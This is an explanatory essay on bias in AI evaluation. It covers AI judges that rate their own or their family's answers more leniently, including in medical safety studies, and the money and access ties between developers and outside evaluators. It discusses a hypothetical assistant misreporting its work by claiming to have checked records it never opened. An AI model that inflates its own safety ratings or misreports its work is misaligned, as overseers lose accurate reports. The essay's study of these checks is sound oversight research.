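The last two columns show how easily a different measure would mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above nearly all the others, even though it gave them lower scores than the outside judges did. This can happen when a judge scores everything severely, so the low scores don't rule out a bias toward its own answers. The two Qwen judges seldom ranked their own answers above a competitor's, so a count of wins would suggest no such bias, but they still ranked those answers higher than any other judge did.

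Answer rank bias can mislead because a model that outside judges already rank highly has little room to gain. Claude Opus 5 looks much fairer than GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure, gaining 0.97 places to GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94. But its win rate implies that it ranked itself 1.04 on average, so outside judges must have ranked it about 2.01, and it could have gained just over one place at most. GPT-5.6 Sol could have gained about 3.7.

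Carelessness can also look like self-preference. A judge that ranked at random would place every answer at 4.5 on average, so if its own answers belonged in seventh place, it would score +2.5 without favouring any model. A little carelessness could explain the small figures for the Qwen judges. Unusual accuracy could explain the figure for Claude Opus 5, since a more accurate judge would rank its own answers first more reliably than the others do if those answers were the best. Neither explanation works for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the outside judges put them slightly below the middle of the list, at about 4.7. The evidence of self-preference is therefore much stronger for the two GPT judges than for the models at either end of the table.

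Ansari and colleagues varied the setup to find out what drives the bias. When they removed the five criteria and asked only for a ranking on 100 of the questions, the bias remained at +1.26. The medical specialty made no clear difference. In a second task, the models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, and the bias fell to between +0.53 and +0.62, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

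In the most informative variation, the judges ranked the same answers to 200 of the questions again, with each answer now labelled with the model that had written it. Their bias towards themselves shrank from 1.24 to 1.15 places, a fall of about 8 percent (0.094 places, with an interval from 0.040 to 0.148). It should have grown if AI judges favoured themselves out of something like loyalty to a name. Seven of the eight judges became slightly less biased, although only the change for Claude Opus 5 was statistically significant by itself.

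So the judges hardly needed names to favour their own answers. They probably respond to something in the writing, such as its style, formatting or the kind of evidence it cites. Awuni and colleagues found a likely mechanism in the four families they studied. Tokens (roughly, words) in answers from a judge's own family were, on average, about twice as predictable to that judge as tokens in other answers. Accounting for this predictability cut the measured favouritism by 61 percent, though this association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the favouritism.

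This can be called allegiance because a prior preference affects the verdict, just as a teacher who believes in short sentences will write them and give higher marks to students who do. Anyone comparing two AI systems needs to know about that preference. It could also be correct. Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers when the study appeared, so nobody yet knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the outside judges had the better medical judgment.

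### When the name does matter

An earlier experiment found that author labels had very large effects on AI models' judgments. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. All three then judged the posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. Claude chose its own post as best 47 percent of the time when the posts had no labels, 60 percent when they had true labels, and 18 percent when its posts carried Gemini's name. False labels moved votes by up to 50 percentage points, but moved ratings of specific qualities such as coherence by no more than 12.

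Reputation influenced these judges more than self-preference did. Gemini chose its own posts 45 percent of the time without labels, but only 11 percent of the time when they were correctly labeled. With every judge, the name "Claude" helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it, regardless of who had written it.

Names mattered a lot in the 2025 experiment and little in the medical study, partly because some of the 2025 labels were false, while the medical study used only true ones. But true labels also moved votes a great deal in 2025, so the material probably matters more. Three 200-word blog posts on the same topic may be about equally good, which leaves a judge with little to go on except the name, whereas medical answers can be wrong or incomplete. The models in the medical study were also newer. With only 30 posts and three judges, the 2025 experiment is too small to show which of these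 differences matters.

In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) found weak evidence that the effect of knowing an answer's author depends on the material. Seven AI judges scored other models' answers with and without the author's name. Naming the author had a negligible effect on factual questions and larger effects on political ones. But of the 18 pairs of judge and author compared on the subjective questions, only two showed a difference significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about one.

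A third experiment conflicts more directly with the medical study. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges. In the raw scores, three rated their own work significantly higher than other models' work and two rated it significantly lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Labels saying that a text was the judge's own or another's did bias the scores, in both directions. Taken alone, this experiment suggests that hiding names is enough, while the medical study suggests that it does almost nothing against self-preference. It is safer to hide the names, which takes little effort, and still check for bias caused by a text's style.

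### Studies that found little or nothing

Some AI judges are biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other AI models had scored as about equally good. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the pair appeared. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same judge consistently chose a given answer when other models had written both. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74 percent of the time against a baseline of 43 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19 percent of the time against a baseline of 42 percent.

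This is good evidence that self-preference is not a fixed property of AI judges. But "equally good" here means rated equal by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have their own preferences. If both overrate the style of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its apparent bias against itself could be accurate judgment.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in risky situations and had three AI judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide by majority vote whether each agent's next action was safe. Some of the agents came from the same companies as the judges, so the researchers checked for favoritism by replacing the overlapping judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and recounting the votes. The share of actions judged safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, and every interval for the change included zero.

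This result is more reassuring about the panel than about its individual judges, because one judge's vote changes the outcome only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on 20 percent of actions, and the judge from the agent's own company wrongly passes 10 percent of the actions it sees, the published figure moves by only 2 percentage points (0.20 × 0.10, assuming the disagreements and errors are unrelated). A panel can therefore hide a sizeable bias in one member, so the result supports using a panel but not trusting that member alone.

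In CAREBench, the odds that an AI judge called a response unacceptable were about 30 percent lower when the response came from the judge's own model family. At those odds, a judge that failed 30 percent of another family's responses would fail about 23 percent of comparable ones from its own. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues estimated this from 7,489 individual decisions, allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. The bias is easy to miss in the ranking of models, which held steady under every way of grading except one, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

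The clearest case of a judge changing a safety result comes from *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026). Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and tested whether four models would notice the gap or answer confidently anyway, which he counted as unsafe. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it judged its own answers unsafe 14 percent of the time, making it the second safest of the four models. The three judges from other companies judged its answers unsafe 30 percent of the time, which put it third, close to the worst.

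This study and CAREBench measured almost exactly the same amount of favouritism, although the first can look like a positive result and the second a negative one. In both, the odds of a favourable judgment were about 1.4 times as high when judge and model shared a developer, after allowing for how strict the judges were. (The interval in Afrasyab's smaller study was wide, from about 1.2 to 1.8.) The models in CAREBench were further apart, with failure rates from 2 to 58 percent, so a modest bias could hardly change their ranking. Afrasyab's middle two models were so close that one lenient judge was enough to reverse their order.

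A related bias appears when a model checks its own work as it goes. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to judge an action as safer when they have just taken it themselves.

### Rescoring without the developer's own judge

Anyone who uses AI judges can run a simple check called leaving the own provider out, where "provider" means the developer. The evaluator has judges from several developers score the system's saved responses, then reports the result with and without the judge from the system's own developer. The responses must stay the same, or a change in the system's behaviour could be mistaken for an effect of changing the judges. The evaluator should exclude the developer's whole model family, since Awuni and colleagues found favouritism even though no judge was given its own writing.

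Afrasyab's figures show what the check produces. Each number is the percentage of a model's 50 responses that the judges counted as unsafe.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | All four judges, averaged | Three judges from other developers, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 26 | 30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16 | 23 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 32 | 33 |

GPT-5.5's own judge rated it unsafe 14 percent of the time, while the three outside judges gave 22, 33 and 36 percent, an average of 30. If a hospital had decided to reject any model that was unsafe more than 20 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would pass with its own judge and fail with the others. A report that gave only the 14 percent or only the 30 percent would hide the fact that the verdict depended on who was judging. Claude Opus 4.8 passes either way, so its verdict is much safer to rely on.

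Part of the 16-point gap for GPT-5.5 reflects general leniency rather than favouritism. GPT-5.5 approved 83 percent of the other three models' responses on average, while the other judges approved 78 percent of the same responses. Subtracting that 5-point difference leaves about 11 points. Grok 4.3 approved its own responses less often than the outside judges did, but it was even stricter with the other models' responses. After the same adjustment, it favoured its own responses by about 4 points.

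Afrasyab warns against treating the right-hand column as a corrected ranking. Dropping a different judge for each model leaves each with a different trio of graders, and some trios are stricter. The order of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 also depends on a few responses, each worth 2 percentage points. The check shows whether a result depends on the judge, but a fair ranking requires the adjustment for leniency and much more data.

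The check also cannot find an error that all the judges share. Two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 responses without knowing which model had written them. The stricter one approved 52 percent and the other 70 percent, while the four AI judges approved between 66 and 84 percent. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the responses that all four AI judges had approved. People therefore also need to grade a sample, including some responses on which the AI judges agreed.

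The check is harder to run on confidential material. When Anthropic had Claude search its records for incidents involving Claude, it could hardly have sent all the transcripts to a competitor. But it could have downloaded an open-weight model, run it on its own computers, and had it rescore a few thousand random transcripts, including many that Claude had judged harmless. If 1 in 500 of the transcripts Claude judged harmless actually contained an incident, a sample of 3,000 of them would include about six. Finding even one would give the company a reason to look further.

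## Choosing and paying the evaluator

An evaluator can replace a lenient AI judge with another company's model in an afternoon. A lenient evaluator is much harder to replace, because the developer being evaluated usually chose that evaluator and often pays it. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses and pays the evaluator comes from pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

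The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement. They put 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years.

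Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the repeat measurements.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7 percent of them broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors made them up.

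Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. Those plants stood to lose the most from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Auditors who worked under both systems at once became more truthful about the plants the researchers had assigned to them, but not about the plants that had hired them. Neither incompetence nor a few dishonest firms can explain that difference.

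Because the plants were selected at random, the effect can be credited to the package as a whole, but not to any one part, since every treated plant got all of them. Random assignment may have mattered most, or the fear of a repeat measurement may have been enough by itself. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, but its effect is hard to isolate because the auditors had by then had a year to learn that the re-checks were serious. The fixed fee was higher than plants usually paid, so some auditors may have been able to afford proper measurements for the first time. Anyone who copies only the central pool therefore can't expect the same 80 percent effect.

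The experiment is also weak evidence about sincere bias. Removing the reason to lie may be enough to stop an auditor who invents readings, but not evaluators who believe their own slanted verdicts, as Moore's agents did even when paid a flat fee. Random assignment should help somewhat, since an evaluator who may never work with a developer again has less chance to grow fond of it, but it would not change convictions the evaluator already had.

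### Who chooses, pays and redacts at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have most of the powers that Gujarat's plants had, and they also control access to the systems being evaluated. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading companies largely decide what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public.

The terms evaluators work under have improved over the past year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts at the time. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI offered all of them payment or free use of its models, regardless of the results, and some declined. Agreements made in autumn 2026 let several evaluators tell the public about the terms they work under.

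In every arrangement in the table, the developer chose the evaluator. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce sets out its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's.

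| Arrangement | Money and resources | Limits on publication | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No fee; free tokens, equipment and workspace | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Ongoing |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity | No agreed standard for reporting when the deal was announced | Investment planned over five years |
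| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo's general policy is to charge a market rate | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models used only internally | Six weeks |

Anthropic also uses SecureBio as an evaluator, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR sets its own priorities, within the access and resources it agreed with OpenAI.

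Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. If it refused that much money, Goodfire is probably not desperate to please OpenAI. But OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's owners might gain far more from a sale than from any evaluation fee.

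OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to screen people before showing them its secrets, but it could also use that power to keep out someone with a reputation for harsh reports. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which at least gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause.

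The right to redact can matter more in practice than the right to veto. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, and Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The difference is partly because the earlier reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's risk report and had seen less confidential information.

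METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and allegiance can bias judgment most when evidence is ambiguous. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators are there to collect.

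NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't pre-approved, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

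These developers granted access voluntarily, so each arrangement lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. Transluce's published terms don't specify who may end the pilot early. They list a larger assessment planned for early 2027, with details still to be settled. The six-week pilot runs from early December to mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its judgment of OpenAI's tests while negotiating the larger assessment with OpenAI. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this problem, because the hope of future access can influence an evaluation without any payment or formal control.

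Unlike Gujarat's auditors, AI evaluators do criticise the companies they assess. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for, among other things, counting a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that included its own tests. METR takes no fee, which removes one source of pressure, but Anthropic still decides whether to give it access.

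### Taking the choice away from the developer

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $3 million a year. The evaluator has a 90 percent chance of being rehired if it publishes a mild verdict and a 50 percent chance if it publishes a harsh one. The harsh verdict therefore costs it 0.4 × $3 million, or $1.2 million, on average. If an outside body instead drew the evaluator's name from a list of five each year, the chance of being rehired would be 20 percent whatever the last verdict was, so a harsh verdict would cost the evaluator nothing.

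A pooled fund would not have this effect if each developer still picked its evaluator, because a harsh evaluator would still lose the same $1.2 million. Whoever sets up a pool should therefore also take away the developer's choice of evaluator. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, but that covers only the funding half of the Gujarat arrangement, not how evaluators are chosen.

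If one developer supplies 60 percent of the money in a voluntary pool, it can threaten to leave, and the evaluators will know it. A compulsory levy, based for example on how much computing power a developer uses for training, would prevent that but needs a law. Someone also has to set the evaluators' fees, and if these are too low, the audits would be as poor as those Gujarat's plants used to get.

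Evaluators would probably become somewhat loyal to the new funder. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may prefer mild reports, and a charity whose donors fear AI may prefer alarming ones. In Gujarat, the new funder was a team of researchers who wanted accurate readings and had no stake in how clean any plant looked. Few organizations are that neutral about AI. A fund can limit the bias by committing the money before the evaluation starts, choosing the evaluator at random, and having no say over the report. The fund's managers might still have strong views, but they would have few ways to reward an evaluator for sharing them.

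Assignment by an outside body has some precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that banks could no longer shop around for ratings. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the board never existed. Taking the choice away from the payer threatens a lot of established business, so AI evaluation may be easier to reform while the industry is still small.

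Evaluators can be drawn by lot even from a short list, although the usual objection is that too few people are qualified. OpenAI and Anthropic both use METR, for example, and an assigned evaluator might know nothing about the risk in question. If five organisations can test a model's hacking skills and two have serious ties to its developer, the draw can use the other three. Even with only two candidates, an evaluator can no longer secure the next contract by being agreeable. If only one organisation is qualified, a draw is impossible, and the best remedy is to pay for training a second. Accenture's planned investment may eventually increase the number of qualified evaluators, but it comes through a partnership with one of the developers that need evaluating.

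Gujarat's re-checks and accuracy bonuses are harder to copy. Technical staff there could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody can check a verdict of "risk is low" about an AI system that way. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team's verdict, they would learn to guess what the second team would say.

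A second team can usefully repeat the parts that have definite answers, such as counting incidents in a set of transcripts. Bonuses could also depend on planted-flaw tests, which use a system with a deliberate defect. If each evaluation costs $2 million and a second team fully repeats one in five, the re-checks add an average of $400,000 per evaluation. That is a lot of money, but without re-checks a fund would be paying for independent evaluations without knowing whether they were accurate.

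### Rotation, cooling-off periods and terms of access

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can stay with one developer, so friendships and habits have less time to form. But each new team has to learn the developer's systems. If that takes two months, a team that rotates every four months spends half its time learning, while one that rotates every two years spends about 8 percent. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraudulent company accounts were more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that long relationships made them more likely. Troubled companies may change auditors more often, so new auditors aren't necessarily to blame, but the finding is still a good reason not to rotate quickly.

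American law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to leave the client after five years, but lets the firm stay. An AI evaluator could similarly replace its lead and a third of its team each year, so that newcomers learn from people who know the systems. This suits the continuous assessments that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends. However, the organisation would still hope to keep the work unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

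A cooling-off period makes people wait before changing jobs. OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors include such periods alongside conflict disclosures, while Charnock and colleagues mention them as a way to protect a developer's trade secrets. A rule that protects secrets must stop evaluators from joining the developer's rivals, while a rule that protects the verdict must stop them from joining the developer they have just judged. A contract that bars only moves to rivals could make bias worse, because the developer under evaluation would become the evaluator's most attractive next employer.

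An expert who agrees to wait a year before joining a developer may give up a $600,000 salary, unless the evaluator's employer can match it. Strict rules may therefore drive away the people the field most needs. A six-month wait with partial pay from a common fund might be a fair compromise, though nobody has tested how long it takes for the hope of a job to stop influencing an evaluator's judgment.

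A developer that negotiates access separately with each evaluator can give friendly ones more, so it should have to offer the same terms to whoever does the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who assess the same risks. The developer would also have to grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse and told the evaluator that reason. It could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would keep control of the text.

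The terms should also cover timing. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when publication would help attackers, but it needs a deadline, or a developer could postpone bad news indefinitely. A regular schedule also makes it harder for developers to invite evaluators only at convenient times. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to run periodically instead of around product launches, although the participating companies still approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

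### Licensing and the law

A licensed verification body is an evaluator that a public authority has approved. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms and those with obvious conflicts of interest, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient firm on the approved list. US regulators had recognised the main credit-rating agencies since 1975, but banks still shopped for favourable ratings. Licensing also gives evaluators a new authority to please, and the paperwork may be too much for small organisations.

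California's SB 813, which Kalkar and colleagues list among the laws enacted in 2026, creates a licence of this kind. A state agency will designate verification organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. But the law doesn't require developers to use one, so a developer that expects a bad verdict can choose not to seek it. A companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems to join a state register by 2029.

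Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from 2028 requires large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", so the developer still hires the auditor, as in the old Gujarat system. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, including the developer's published safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether the system is trustworthy. That may be an advantage, since it is easier to check whether a company did what it promised than to judge a model's character.

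Connecticut comes closer to outside selection. Its pilot programme lets the state choose up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against standards the state sets.

Two federal proposals, neither enacted as of November 2026, would create national licences for evaluators. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have a federal AI standards centre license organisations to assess the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to have an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. If it covered six developers, evaluators would have to complete 12 assessments a year, and the shortage of qualified people would soon become a practical problem. Either proposal could be amended to assign evaluators at random with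 few other changes.

A commissioner can use much of the Gujarat package without waiting for a law. A hospital group that wants an AI system evaluated could list three qualified organisations, remove any with serious ties, and ask a university to draw one of the remaining names. It could pay the full fee into an account that the developer doesn't control, and set aside money for a second team to re-check a sample. It should get the developer to agree to the terms of access and publication before the draw, when the developer doesn't yet know which evaluator it will get.

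## Fixing the plan before the results are seen

Even an evaluator whom the developer neither chose nor paid makes many decisions during the work, most with more than one reasonable answer. If the evaluator makes them after seeing the results, allegiance can sway each one unnoticed. **Pre-registration** means making a dated record of the questions, methods and decision rules before seeing the results. Medicine and psychology have used it long enough to provide some evidence of how well it works.

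### Seven choice points in one evaluation

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether an AI assistant misreports its own work, for instance by claiming to have checked a record it never opened. An evaluator gives the assistant 400 office tasks and reads the transcripts. The hospital group will reject the assistant if it misreports its work in more than 5 percent of tasks.

The evaluator first decides which risks to test. An assistant might leak patients' details or obey instructions hidden in an email, but a report seldom lists the risks that weren't tested. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

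The plan should also set how hard evaluators will try to draw out bad behaviour. If one style of prompt makes the assistant lie once in every 100 attempts on average, ten attempts have about a 10 percent chance of producing a lie, and 300 attempts have about a 95 percent chance. An evaluator who likes the assistant may feel that ten honest answers are enough, while one who distrusts it may keep going until it lies.

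The evaluator also decides which runs to exclude. Suppose the assistant's tools crashed in 30 runs, and six of the 12 clear violations came from those runs. Excluding them cuts the rate of clear violations from 3 percent to 1.6 percent. An evaluator could defend excluding them because the test setup caused the crashes, or keeping them because tools crash in hospitals too.

Grading makes the biggest difference here. With all 400 runs included, there are 12 in which the assistant plainly claims to have done something it didn't do. Another 20 are ambiguous. In one, it opens two of the three files and then reports that it has checked the patient's records, which could be a lie, a careless summary or a fair reading of the task.

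| Grading rule | Calculation | Rate | Result at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only clear violations | 12/400 | 3.0% | Pass |
| Leave ambiguous transcripts out altogether | 12/380 | 3.2% | Pass |
| Count each ambiguous transcript as half a violation | 22/400 | 5.5% | Fail |
| Count every ambiguous transcript | 32/400 | 8.0% | Fail |

There are good arguments for both the 3 percent and the 8 percent. Calling a mistake a lie is unfair to the developer and tells the hospital something false. But nurses will act on a wrong statement whatever the reason for it, so a cautious hospital may want to count all the ambiguous transcripts. Evaluators who decide case by case can also end up on opposite sides of the threshold. If Ruth counts four of the ambiguous transcripts and Omar counts 14, she reports 4 percent and he reports 6.5 percent.

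The evaluator also chooses the threshold and how to apply it. For the 12 clear violations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the assistant's violation rate is about 1.7 to 5.2 percent. The assistant passes if only its measured rate must be below 5 percent, but fails if the whole interval must be. Any sharp cut-off also exaggerates small differences. *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* gives the example of depression trials that count a patient who improves by 50 percent as responding to treatment and one who improves by 49 percent as not responding.

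Evaluators then have to word the verdict. They could describe the same 3 percent rate of false reports as "met the hospital's standard" or as "gave staff a false report about once in every 33 tasks."

Finally, someone decides what to publish. Readers can apply their own rule if a report lists 12 clear and 20 ambiguous cases, but not if it gives only "3 percent". The developer may influence this decision through redaction rights or comments on a draft. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues discloses that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but none to the conclusions.

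With just two defensible options at each of these seven points, there are 2⁷, or 128, ways to run the same evaluation.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because the company's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold.

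METR had read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, said it was more likely too high than too low, and then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that progress on one leading indicator had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought that describing the result as roughly two would have informed readers better than describing it as less than two.

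If the 1.97 estimate was right, the public sentence was true. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean that the threshold was still some distance away, and an estimate 1.5 percent below it, with far more uncertainty than that, doesn't support this reading. The public report did include some warning. SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic had an interest in staying below its own threshold, while METR's preferred wording sounds more urgent, which suits an organisation that exists to warn about AI risks. METR's wording is still the better summary of the private version.

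In November, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, measured by a composite score from many tests. Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, report how the estimate changes with choices made in the analysis.

| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
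|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, including recent unreleased Anthropic models | About 1.9 |
| Earlier estimate, without those recent models | About 1.7 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The confidence interval for the main estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumption about difficulty. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

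The choice of baseline also affects the result. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's baseline as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. If that rate was 20 percent above METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

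"Research" could also mean the output of individual researchers, for which the estimated speed-ups are much larger. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and in all his models each researcher's output rose by a factor of more than 2, though others at METR disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they had sped up by a factor of about 12.

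These figures can all be right. Better models come from more computing power and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. On Cotra's simple assumptions, AI can double overall progress only if algorithms improve two to three times as fast as before, which requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast, the square of that speedup. A writer could therefore truthfully say of the same company that it has not quite doubled its pace or that it has made its researchers many times faster.

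Before anyone knew whether the result would be above or below 2, a plan could have fixed the quantity to estimate, the baseline, the models to include and the sentence to publish if the result was close to 2, though it could not have shown which estimate was correct.

### Does fixing the plan change results?

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 percent) did. All of the later trials had registered their outcomes in a public database before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

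Registration could produce this drop by stopping investigators from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Seven of the earlier papers never specified a main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If their investigators had been free to make that measure the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded anyway. That range is close to the rate before 2000.

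But all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials used tougher comparisons, since 60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones used a placebo. They state that their study can't show that registration caused the change.

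Deaths from any cause offer a partial check, because investigators can't easily redefine them. The share of trials that reduced deaths did not differ significantly between the two periods (p = 0.29). This is weak evidence that flexible outcomes produced many of the early successes, because many early trials were too small to detect an effect on deaths.

Any before-and-after comparison can confuse the effect of one change with the effects of others. If an AI evaluator began registering its plans next year and then gave more systems failing grades, the systems, the tests and the staff would all have changed too.

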